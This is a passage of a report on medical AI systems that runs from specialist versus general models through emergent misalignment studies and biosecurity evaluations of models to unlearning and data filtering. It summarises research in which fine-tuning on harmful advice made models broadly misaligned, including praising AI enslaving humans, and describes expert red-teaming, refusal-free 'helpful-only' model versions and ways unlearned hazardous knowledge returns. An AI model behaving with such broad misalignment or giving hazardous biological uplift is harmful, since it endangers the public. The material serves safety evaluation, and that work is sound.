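Whether the orchestrator will still help future models is uncertain. SMARTmania's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla* notes that the study leaves out the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and that the researchers argue the benefit need not disappear as models improve. The GPT-5.5 result supports that argument. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to want the benefit to last. Suleyman told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*, that models would become commodities and that the value would lie in the orchestration layer.

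### Could a specialist model replace the general one?

Microsoft's own researchers weakened the idea that medical AI needs a specialist model. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Harsha Nori, Eric Horvitz and others gave GPT-4 no extra medical training and changed only how they prompted it. Their method, Medprompt, finds practice questions similar to the one being asked and shows GPT-4 the reasoning it had previously written for them. It then asks the question several times, reordering the answer options each time, and takes the most common answer. With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medicine.

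Medprompt also raised GPT-4's scores in law, accounting and electrical engineering, so the method was not specific to medicine. Within a year, a better general model had made most of its techniques unnecessary. In *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), Nori and others found that OpenAI's o1-preview did better with an ordinary prompt than GPT-4 had done with Medprompt, and that giving o1-preview worked examples tended to lower its score.

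Fine-tuning for medicine has a mixed record too. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared medical models with the general models they were built from. When each model saw three worked examples, the medical language models won 12.1% of their comparisons, lost 38.2%, and statistically tied the rest. Earlier claims of improvement had often rested on prompts that suited the medical model better.

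More recent comparisons have had mixed results. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products made for clinicians. The general models did better on 1,000 items covering medical knowledge and the quality of clinical answers. But a clinical product may run on a general model, so this comparison tests how well companies have built their products and only indirectly tests specialist training.

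The best result for specialised models comes from *DxDirector*, which describes a model with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained to conduct a diagnosis from beginning to end. Its developers tested it on 26,018 cases, including New England Journal of Medicine cases and inpatients at leading Chinese hospitals. They report that it needed less help from physicians and was more accurate than GPT-4o, o1-preview, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, some of which have nearly 100 times as many parameters. It also beat much larger medical models, which suggests that training on how to conduct a diagnosis helped more than training on medical text. Cheap, specialised diagnosis is therefore a realistic aim. But all four general models are older than GPT-5, so the result does not show that a specialised model could match the system Microsoft tested.

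These comparisons concern medical skill, and a model can become a medical specialist without losing its other abilities. Google made MedGemma by training its general model Gemma 3 further on medical text and images. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren et al., 2025) describes a model that became much better at medicine while keeping Gemma's general capabilities. Those capabilities are useful to doctors, because ordinary knowledge helps with patients, but they also mean that specialising the model did not confine it to medicine.

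A model trained from the start on only biomedical text would come closer to having its limit in the weights. Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues (2024) trained one, *BioMedLM*, using only abstracts and full articles from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. It has 2.7 billion parameters and scored 57.3% on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions on which GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 79.1%. BioMedLM is tiny by current standards, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gap comes from its narrow training data and how much from its size. There may also be too little good medical text to train a very large model on that alone.

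Such a model would also contain hazardous biology. PubMed covers virology, toxicology and bacterial genetics, so a developer who wanted to exclude the hazardous material would have to set another limit within medicine.

### The models Microsoft is building

Microsoft is developing two models that could eventually replace GPT-5 in its medical work. One of them, MAI-Thinking-1, is a reasoning model for general use, released on 2 June 2026. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) says the company chose the training data to provide "broad general-purpose coverage". The data contain more than ten trillion tokens, or fragments of words, and include Wikipedia, academic journals, books, public code from GitHub and a large sample of the web. Microsoft says this variety helps a model generalise across domains.

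Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, and practised editing files, running tests and recovering from mistakes. The model is a mixture of experts, with about a trillion parameters, of which it uses only 35 billion at a time. The "experts" are parts of the network that the model selects for each fragment of text. They do not correspond neatly to subjects, so Microsoft could not make a medical model by keeping a medical expert and discarding the rest.

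The company presents MAI-Thinking-1 as a step towards humanist superintelligence, which Suleyman's essay says tends to be domain-specific. No part of the model's training is domain-specific, so if MAI-DxO ran on it, the limit to medicine would still come from the orchestrator's instructions.

Microsoft would at least know more about what shaped them. It trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, without distillation (training on another company's model outputs), and used classifiers to filter out sensitive material. The summary does not specify which biology, if any, the classifiers removed. Microsoft AI argues that a developer who cannot account for what shaped a model cannot fully understand its behaviour. By that standard, Microsoft cannot fully understand the GPT-5 system that produced its results in *Science*.

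Microsoft is building the other model with Mayo Clinic, and both expect to release it in 2027. Mayo Clinic (2026) announced the project on the day MAI-Thinking-1 came out. Mayo will own the model and use it first in its own clinics, and Microsoft plans to offer access to organisations worldwide through its Azure cloud. The training data includes Mayo's health records with patients' identities removed.

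Mayo describes the model as purpose-built for healthcare, in contrast to general-purpose AI. It also promises support for the "broadest scope of clinical reasoning", which would have to include infectious disease and poisoning. The announcement doesn't specify a base model or training method. If Microsoft further trains an existing general model, the limit to medicine will come from fine-tuning. If it trains a new model on medical text alone, more of the limit will be in the weights.

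Microsoft seems much more likely to continue training a general model than to train one from scratch on medical data. A clinician needs language, arithmetic and an understanding of how people live, and patient records are a poor way to teach a model these things. Microsoft now has a general model with these abilities, and would give up that head start only if it were unusually committed to containment.

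When the model is released, outsiders will be able to check some of this by giving it the software problems on which Microsoft tested MAI-Thinking-1 and comparing the scores. If the medical model does about as well, its weights are not limited to medicine. Poor results would be harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may have taught it only to decline such work. An evaluator with the access to train the model could then fine-tune it on a few hundred programming examples. If its scores quickly became high, that would suggest it had kept the ability all along, whereas slow progress would suggest it was learning to program for the first time.

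Customers who use the model through Azure will not have its weights, so they cannot retrain it unless Microsoft offers that as a service. Even a limit added by fine-tuning will therefore be harder to remove than it would be in a model that anyone could download. A hospital should therefore ask which base model Mayo used, how much of the training material was medical, and whether customers may fine-tune the finished model.

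### Does medical training affect only medical behaviour?

Microsoft AI says that MAI-Thinking-1's progress in mathematics gives the company confidence that the model's intelligence will generalise to other fields over time. Harmful behaviour can also generalise. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for the idea of AI enslaving humans.

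Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with medical advice in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on ordinary health questions paired with subtly harmful answers. They then asked the models about other subjects, such as how to make money quickly or what they would do as ruler of the world, and a second language model scored each reply for coherence and harmful intent. Models trained on this dataset or on one of two similar ones, about risky investments and dangerous sports, gave harmful replies up to 40% of the time, and more than 99% of their replies were coherent. A comparable open model trained on insecure code had given harmful replies only 6% of the time, and about a third of its output was incoherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

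Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a likely explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and harmful behaviour spread beyond each of them. They then found a pattern in the model's internal activity that is also strong when it processes the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model behave badly, and suppressing it made a misaligned one behave better. The model seems to have learned to act like the kind of person who would give such advice and who would behave badly in other situations too.

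In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to keep the damage within medicine, as a careful developer would. They wanted a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved well. When they mixed in good advice on other subjects, the model either became harmful in general or failed to learn the bad medical advice. They succeeded only when they penalised the model directly for changing its answers outside medicine. Becoming harmful in general took a smaller change to the weights and was more stable than becoming harmful only in medicine. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted back towards general harmfulness. This is the most direct evidence against the assumption that training on one subject affects only that subject.

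The damage is fairly easy to repair once it is noticed. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred examples of harmless answers. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a single direction in a model's internal activity whose removal suppressed most of the harmful behaviour. A direction taken from one fine-tuned model also worked on models trained on different bad advice. To prevent the damage in the first place, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added an instruction to the training examples that openly asked for the bad behaviour. Training then put less pressure on the model to adopt the behaviour generally, and the model behaved much better when the instruction was absent.

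The researchers used harmful advice on purpose, and correct advice did not have the same effect in OpenAI's experiments, so these results don't imply that good medical training makes a model malicious. Honest mistakes in hospital records are less worrying than a batch of bad synthetic examples or deliberate tampering with the data would be. In mixtures of correct and incorrect advice, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only when at least about a quarter of the examples were wrong. The error rate among the reviewed emergency diagnoses was lower, at 18%, and a mistaken diagnosis in a record is different from advice that would hurt the person asking.

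Clinical validation could miss the problem because it tests a medical model only on medicine. A developer who fine-tunes a model for healthcare should ask it the same non-medical questions before and after training, and a hospital can ask to see both sets of answers. A Mayo model made by fine-tuning would need this check. MAI-DxO's orchestrator does not create this particular risk because it does not change the model weights.

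## Testing a medical model for knowledge useful to weapons makers

MAI-DxO's orchestrator limits what the system does but doesn't change GPT-5's knowledge of biology. An assessor checking a medical system for knowledge useful for biological weapons therefore has to test the underlying model. Developers and outside evaluators test such models in four main ways. They ask factual questions, set troubleshooting problems, have experts probe for hazardous help, and run trials in which novices attempt biological work with and without AI. By 2025, general models were outscoring experts on some of the hardest written tests. The largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices, but so few participants succeeded that it could easily have missed a real benefit.

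### What medicine and weapons work have in common

A doctor who treats infections needs to know how pathogens cause disease and spread, how the body fights them, and why some become resistant to treatment. The same knowledge could help someone who wanted to cause an outbreak. A weapons maker also needs other skills that diagnosis doesn't require.

| Skill useful to a weapons maker | Does diagnosis need it? |
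|---|---|
| Understanding how pathogens cause disease and spread | Yes |
| Understanding immunity and why it fails | Yes |
| Understanding resistance to treatment | Yes |
| Working out why laboratory work failed | Partly: doctors question odd results, but laboratory staff fix the tests |
| Obtaining a dangerous agent | No |
| Producing it | No |
| Delivering it | No |
| Hands-on laboratory technique | No: other people carry out the tests |

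A model with only the skills needed for diagnosis would be much less useful to a weapons maker than one with every skill on the list, so the idea that a specialized medical model would be safer has some merit. But this doesn't apply to a general model such as GPT-5, which also learned biology that doctors don't need.

Troubleshooting is the least obvious overlap. A scientist whose experiment has failed ranks the possible errors and looks for tests to distinguish them, much as MAI-DxO's panel does with diseases. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026, describes such work as involving failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Doctors face equally messy evidence. Medprompt's gains carried over from medicine to other subjects, and MAI-DxO's procedure might likewise make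 a model better at troubleshooting experiments. Evaluators could check this by running the troubleshooting tests with and without the procedure.

A related concern is that training a model to be better at useful biology also makes it better at hazardous biology. Comparing one model's medical and hazard scores before and after specialist training is more informative than comparing scores across many models, because larger models tend to improve at everything. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, allows such a comparison. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5 further on data for beneficial work in the life sciences, such as drug discovery. The new model scored 63.2% on a test of practical laboratory reasoning, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5, and the two were comparable outside biology.

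OpenAI also ran six tests that it uses to judge biological and chemical risk. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all but virology troubleshooting, a subject OpenAI had not specifically trained it on. So training for beneficial purposes did not carry over to all of the hazard tests, but it probably did to some, though some of the other five results may have been ties.

GPT-Rosalind is a research model, and a model trained on patient records would presumably pick up less laboratory skill. But a developer of a medical model could publish the same kind of comparison. Mayo Clinic and Microsoft, for example, could run the same hazard tests on their model and on whatever base model they started from. A test result also applies only to the computing budget that the evaluators used. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computation per answer as GPT-Rosalind, did better than it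 on the tests of virology and threat creation.

### Knowledge questions

The simplest tests measure what a model knows. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a set of long-form questions about creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that has worked with dangerous agents in national security, and put them to a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, trained not to refuse. This version seemed able to bring together relevant information on every stage of the process.

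OpenAI and Gryphon also wrote multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually gain from experience and seldom write down. The answers are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field. All the models that OpenAI tested scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score for individual experts with PhDs, but none reached 80%, the score for the experts' consensus answers. The questions are unpublished, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them.

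Such tests are cheap to run, and a developer can repeat them on every new version of a model. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a novice could extract it, recognise it as correct or use it. Multiple-choice tests are especially likely to overstate how much a model would help a novice, because each question states the problem and lists the right answer among the options.

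A low score is only modestly reassuring. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or more time might bring out ability that the tests missed. If the evaluators tested only the public version, a low score might also mean the model refused to answer.

### Troubleshooting questions

Experiments in biology often fail, and finding out why takes experience. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure the ability to troubleshoot virology experiments. Each question describes a practical problem in a virology laboratory and asks what would explain or fix it.

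For GPT-5, SecureBio ran this test and two others in the same style. The OpenAI card gives the results:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting in virology | 41.4% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | The same skill, for human pathogens of biosecurity concern | 53.7% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | General laboratory work with genetic material | 48.0% | 32.4% |

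GPT-5 outscored the human experts even though their questions were chosen to suit their specialities. The experts' low scores do not mean that they are bad at their jobs. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question lists four to ten statements, and the person or model has to identify all the true ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in a thousand. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up, but they could not ask a colleague, as they would in a real laboratory.

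Those scores date from the summer of 2025. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61% on the VCT, about as well as teams of top virologists. Part of the rise may come from changes to the test, because the number of questions differs between reports. OpenAI used 350 questions, and Hindustan Times gives the number as 322. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives 279 but used only the 107 that need no images. GPT-5 scored 46.0% on the text-only questions, higher than on the full set. Anyone comparing two models therefore has to check that both were tested on the same version.

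The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers methods with potential dual uses and leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, so its name can make its contents sound more hazardous than they are. A model that scores high could help in a virology laboratory, including one that develops vaccines. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is more directly relevant, because biosecurity experts chose its pathogens for their potential use in weapons.

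The claim that AI outperforms virologists is true only of particular tests, and the choice of format has a large effect. OpenAI adapted 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures so that the model had to write its own answer. Every model it had tested by August 2025 scored below the median expert, who got 42%. OpenAI built another test from 52 procedures that working scientists had used and that are not available online. GPT-5 scored highest, only one percentage point above the next model.

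Removing the refusals from GPT-5 did not raise its scores on SecureBio's question tests. The public version rarely refused these questions, and the helpful-only version, which is trained not to refuse, scored lower on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, at 42.9%. The extra training may make a model somewhat less capable, so an evaluator should test both versions and use the higher score.

### Tasks with tools, and probing by experts

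Question tests check only a model's answers, but real biology work takes many steps and a lot of software. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can do such work as agents, on tasks that combine biology with programming. Leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In one demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote and ran the instructions for a laboratory robot, which then joined pieces of DNA.

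GPT-5's results on work of this kind were uneven. In SecureBio's tests, reported by OpenAI, the helpful-only version scored 0.975 out of 1 on a DNA design task but only 0.15 on a laboratory automation task, where the human baseline was 0.22. The public version refused all of these prompts. These results are more informative about a general model used as an agent than about MAI-DxO, which has no laboratory tools. They would become relevant if a hospital or research institute connected the same model to its equipment.

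In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get hazardous help from the model. SecureBio did this with GPT-5 on selected topics, compared the results with OpenAI's analysis of the steps an attacker would need to complete, and judged the helpful-only version broadly similar to the earlier o3 model. Unlike a fixed set of questions, specialists can follow up a vague answer, notice a mistake that would ruin the work, and combine several harmless-looking requests.

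The method's main weakness is that experts bring their own knowledge. They ask better questions than a novice would and fill gaps in the answers without noticing, so they may overestimate how much the model would help a beginner. They can better judge how much it would help someone who already has training. The evaluators also keep most of the details private, for good reason, so a hospital has to take their conclusions largely on trust.

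### Trials with novices

Trials measure uplift directly by giving some people a model and others only the internet. The early trials were small and mostly found no significant uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the published studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift. In 2024, an exercise with 15 teams of mock attackers found no significant difference between teams with a model and teams with only the web. Anthropic also found no significant difference in a trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts. Two laboratory trials in 2025 had eight and ten participants, too few to show much.

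Later models gave different results. The same comparison gives uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, both released in May 2025. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials with novices showed notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons. This helped persuade the company to place Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3.

Zhang and colleagues' own trial, which produced the fourfold figure for novices' accuracy, was larger, with 57 novices and eight sets of tasks. Participants could use several models and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The fourfold figure is a ratio of odds, so it slightly overstates the result. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. On the VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts.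 Most novices with models also reported little trouble with the models' safeguards.

The result is less reliable than it looks because ten people did nearly all the written tests, sometimes with a model and sometimes without. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice's help, so a participant could do well by copying the model's answer. Copying still counts as uplift if the task is to answer a question, but in a laboratory someone has to put the answer into practice, and mistakes waste time and materials.

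Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers were off. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, in which they attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training, but no procedures or instruction in the techniques. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

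The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models was 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or with models more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

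After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a novice is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind with a language model as without one. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. At the central estimate, a novice with a 10% chance of completing a task alone would have about a 14% chance with a language model. That chance would be about 7% at the lower end of the interval and about 26% at the upper end.

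The interval includes 1, which means no effect, but extends well above it, so the trial does not establish whether models help. The same analysis puts the probability of some benefit at about 85%, which is suggestive but well short of proof. The trial provides decent evidence against very large effects, so models of that period probably did not make ordinary novices five or ten times as likely to complete such a task.

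Some of the other results also point to a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were completed by more people in the model group than in the internet group. A would-be attacker with more than eight weeks might turn that kind of progress into success, though the trial did not test this.

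Participants did not make full use of the models. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and two-fifths of those with access to models never uploaded a picture. Those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots found a similar gap between the knowledge in the models and what lay people got from them.

The trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker and others harder. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one continuous project. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

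These results are also for old models. The trial began on 26 June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about the model that produced MAI-DxO's published results, and none about GPT-5.5.

### Why the models did not help more

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans disagree with the many people who read the trial as proof that hands-on skill was the obstacle. Their analysis of the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, a joint project of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, concentrated on one task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting any practical work. That choice needs no manual skill, so a model ought to help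 with it.

The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials as having chosen correctly. According to the notebooks, many of them had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their last attempt with the right materials and the right method. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the practical part was about 41% if measured against those 29, rather than 21% of the 56. Poor technique therefore explains fewer of the failures than the original analysis suggested.

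The models often gave wrong advice at this stage. Hindustan Times quotes Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, as saying they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If so, the next trial could well find more uplift than the last.

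The 41% figure is probably the highest the data allow, because the 29 people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more capable than the rest, and those who chose wrongly might have failed at the practical work anyway. Newer models' better advice also may not improve novices' results. Settling the question would take another trial with current models and either many more participants or easier tasks that more people can complete. Until then, the 2025 trial gives little reason for confidence about a medical product that runs on a 2026 model.

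### How developers rate these models

Developers use test results to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a preset level of dangerous ability at which they require stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and the next level up is "Critical".

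OpenAI rated the reasoning version of GPT-5 High as a precaution, mainly to have safeguards ready for later, more capable versions. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI writes that it does not have "definitive evidence" that the model meets the definition, and describes it as on the cusp. The rating therefore doesn't prove that MAI-DxO runs on a model that can help novices make weapons, though it does mean that OpenAI could not rule this out.

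The trend is clearer in the ratings for later models. OpenAI also treats GPT-5.5, the model with which MAI-DxO got its best score on the journal cases, as High. OpenAI states that the test results for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its specialist version of GPT-5.5, met the High threshold but not the Critical one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company gave a High rating to one of its fast "Instant" models for the first time in May 2026. Two months later, it treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High, including the cheapest, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

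A hospital can no longer assume that choosing a smaller or cheaper model will avoid the problem. So many of OpenAI's recent models now share the rating that an assessor needs the underlying scores to tell whether one model is more capable than another.

OpenAI rates each kind of danger separately. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. That rating covers the ability to find and exploit security flaws, not biological danger. If Microsoft runs MAI-DxO on Astra, a hospital should ask for Astra's biological rating and test scores. It should also ask about cybersecurity, because a medical system may run on hospital networks.

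### The sceptics' case

Sceptics point out that biological attacks are extremely rare, even though dangerous information has long been public. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim observes that "most people don't want to do terrorism". The few who do seldom have the expertise and resources to make a biological weapon. A medical model that repeats what is already in textbooks would change little for them.

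One of Zhang and colleagues' results supports this view. In a long virology task, the researchers gave every participant the published paper describing the underlying method. Novices with models did no better than those without, scoring 0.53 against 0.58. The researchers suspect that the paper already provided the help that the models would otherwise have given. The task had other problems, including model refusals and incomplete instructions, so the result is only suggestive.

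Few people start with the right paper in front of them. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there is a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between typing a question and having to search for all the pieces. A model still adds less when the information is already public, especially for people who know what to look for. For novices, finding and combining the information may be most of the difficulty.

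The stronger objection is that weapons makers are limited mainly by practical skill. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a dangerous agent is far from simple even for someone who has the genetic material. Written tests can't measure whether someone has steady hands or recognises a contaminated sample. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two large trials and concludes that AI may help much more with analysis at a computer than with physical work.

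In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak reply that "practical skill" lumps together things that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, and can learn to follow a whole procedure in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which many thousands of students learn every year.

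Hong's trial supports only part of this argument. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But more than nine in ten people in each group failed to complete the central sequence in eight weeks, even with a well-equipped laboratory and no need for secrecy. Basic skills may be easy to learn individually but hard to combine. SecureBio also has a stake in the argument, since it designs the VCT and tests models for OpenAI.

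The sceptics are probably right that hands-on work still stops most novices, but this may not always be true. Troubleshooting takes longest to learn on Jia and colleagues' scale, and models have overtaken experts at it on some written tests. A model can't do the physical work, but it may reduce the number of failures a person has to work through alone. Hong's trial excluded people with laboratory training, who could gain more from this help than novices.

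Another objection is that a diagnostic product does not have to reveal all the information its model can produce. A doctor who uses MAI-DxO as intended will never see an answer about laboratory methods. Installing it also gives an attacker very little beyond the direct access to GPT-5 that anyone can already get.

Both points are fair, and they support the claim that a well-designed medical product adds little risk. To show that the system lacks dangerous ability, a developer still needs low test scores from the model itself. A developer who claims only that the product keeps the knowledge out of reach should have red-teamers attack the finished product with the access that patients, doctors and hospital administrators would have.

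A hospital can ask which of the two the developer has tested. For the model, it should ask for scores on a test of pathogens of concern as well as the VCT, with expert scores on the same version. It should also ask the developer to confirm that the evaluators also used a version of the model that does not refuse requests. If the developer gave an existing model further medical training, the hospital should ask for the scores before and after.

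## Removing hazardous biology while keeping medical skill

If a developer could remove hazardous biology from a model's weights and leave the medicine, the model would lack the dangerous ability whatever the prompt. A focus on medicine would then be a much stronger boundary than an orchestrator's instructions. Researchers have tried training a finished model to forget, filtering the text before training, and steering unwanted knowledge into parameters that they later delete. Filtering and steering have removed whole subjects from small models with little damage to distantly related subjects. Performance on closely related subjects sometimes drops, and infectious disease is the area of medicine closest to hazardous biology.

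### Unlearning after training

Unlearning changes the weights of a finished model until it does badly on a chosen subject. It costs far less than retraining a large model, and a company can apply it to a general model it already has.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the field's standard test and its best-known method. The test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on biology, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), and others on chemistry and cybersecurity. It is a proxy because the questions cover knowledge close to weapons work but leave out the most dangerous details. To check that a model has kept its other knowledge, researchers usually use MMLU, a test of 57 subjects ranging from law to virology.

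The method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), changes the patterns of numbers that a model computes as it reads. RMU adjusts a few of the model's middle layers until hazardous text produces patterns that resemble random noise. It also penalises any change in the patterns that harmless text produces. Whenever the hazardous subject comes up, the later layers receive noise, and the model answers badly.

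Much of the knowledge seems to remain in the model after unlearning. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used RMU on a small model's knowledge of biology and then trained the model on biology again. It regained its original performance in biology after 13 million tokens, while a model that had never seen articles on biology or neighbouring subjects needed 92 million to reach the same level.

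Even training on harmless text can undo this kind of unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, a related technique that also scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, and found that it quickly stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning an "unlearned" model on patient records might therefore bring back some hazardous knowledge, much as it can weaken refusals.

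*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that an unlearned model tends to give wrong answers where a refusal would be safer, and that a wrong answer may still contain information useful to an attacker.

### Filtering the training text

A developer can instead remove the hazardous text before training so that the model can't memorize it. A classifier scores each document, and the developer replaces those above a chosen threshold with the same amount of harmless text, then trains the model from scratch.

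O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, the largest in this group of experiments whose size is public. They compiled a list of terms from papers on hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict filter, used only in a short final stage, had a classifier check those documents before removing any. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

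The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on WMDP's biology questions. When they had to judge each answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on hazardous-biology papers, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. Filtering did not appear to harm performance on general knowledge, common sense, or school and college biology.

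The effect on medical skill is harder to judge from these results. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their test of the remaining biology knowledge because both overlap with the WMDP questions. That was reasonable for their purposes, but virology is the subject where a developer of medical AI would most expect performance to suffer. Anatomy, clinical knowledge and two other medical subjects are included in an average across 53 MMLU subjects. A 20-point drop in each of these four would lower that average by only 1.5 points if all subjects counted equally.

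Anthropic's experiment removed less hazardous knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a "medium" model on the rest. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost about a third of its above-chance accuracy. Its scores on tests of chemistry and biology, code, prose and mathematics did not drop significantly. With more aggressive filtering, chemistry and biology scores fell the most.

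Chen and colleagues also found it hard to define what to remove. A large model with written instructions was the best at sorting artificial documents into harmful and harmless, but adding it to the filter slightly raised the harmful-question score of the model trained on the filtered data. They suspect that real documents differed from the artificial ones and that harm is too nuanced to specify in a short prompt.

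Dropping whole documents is also wasteful, because a useful textbook chapter can be discarded over one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, at 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep biology.

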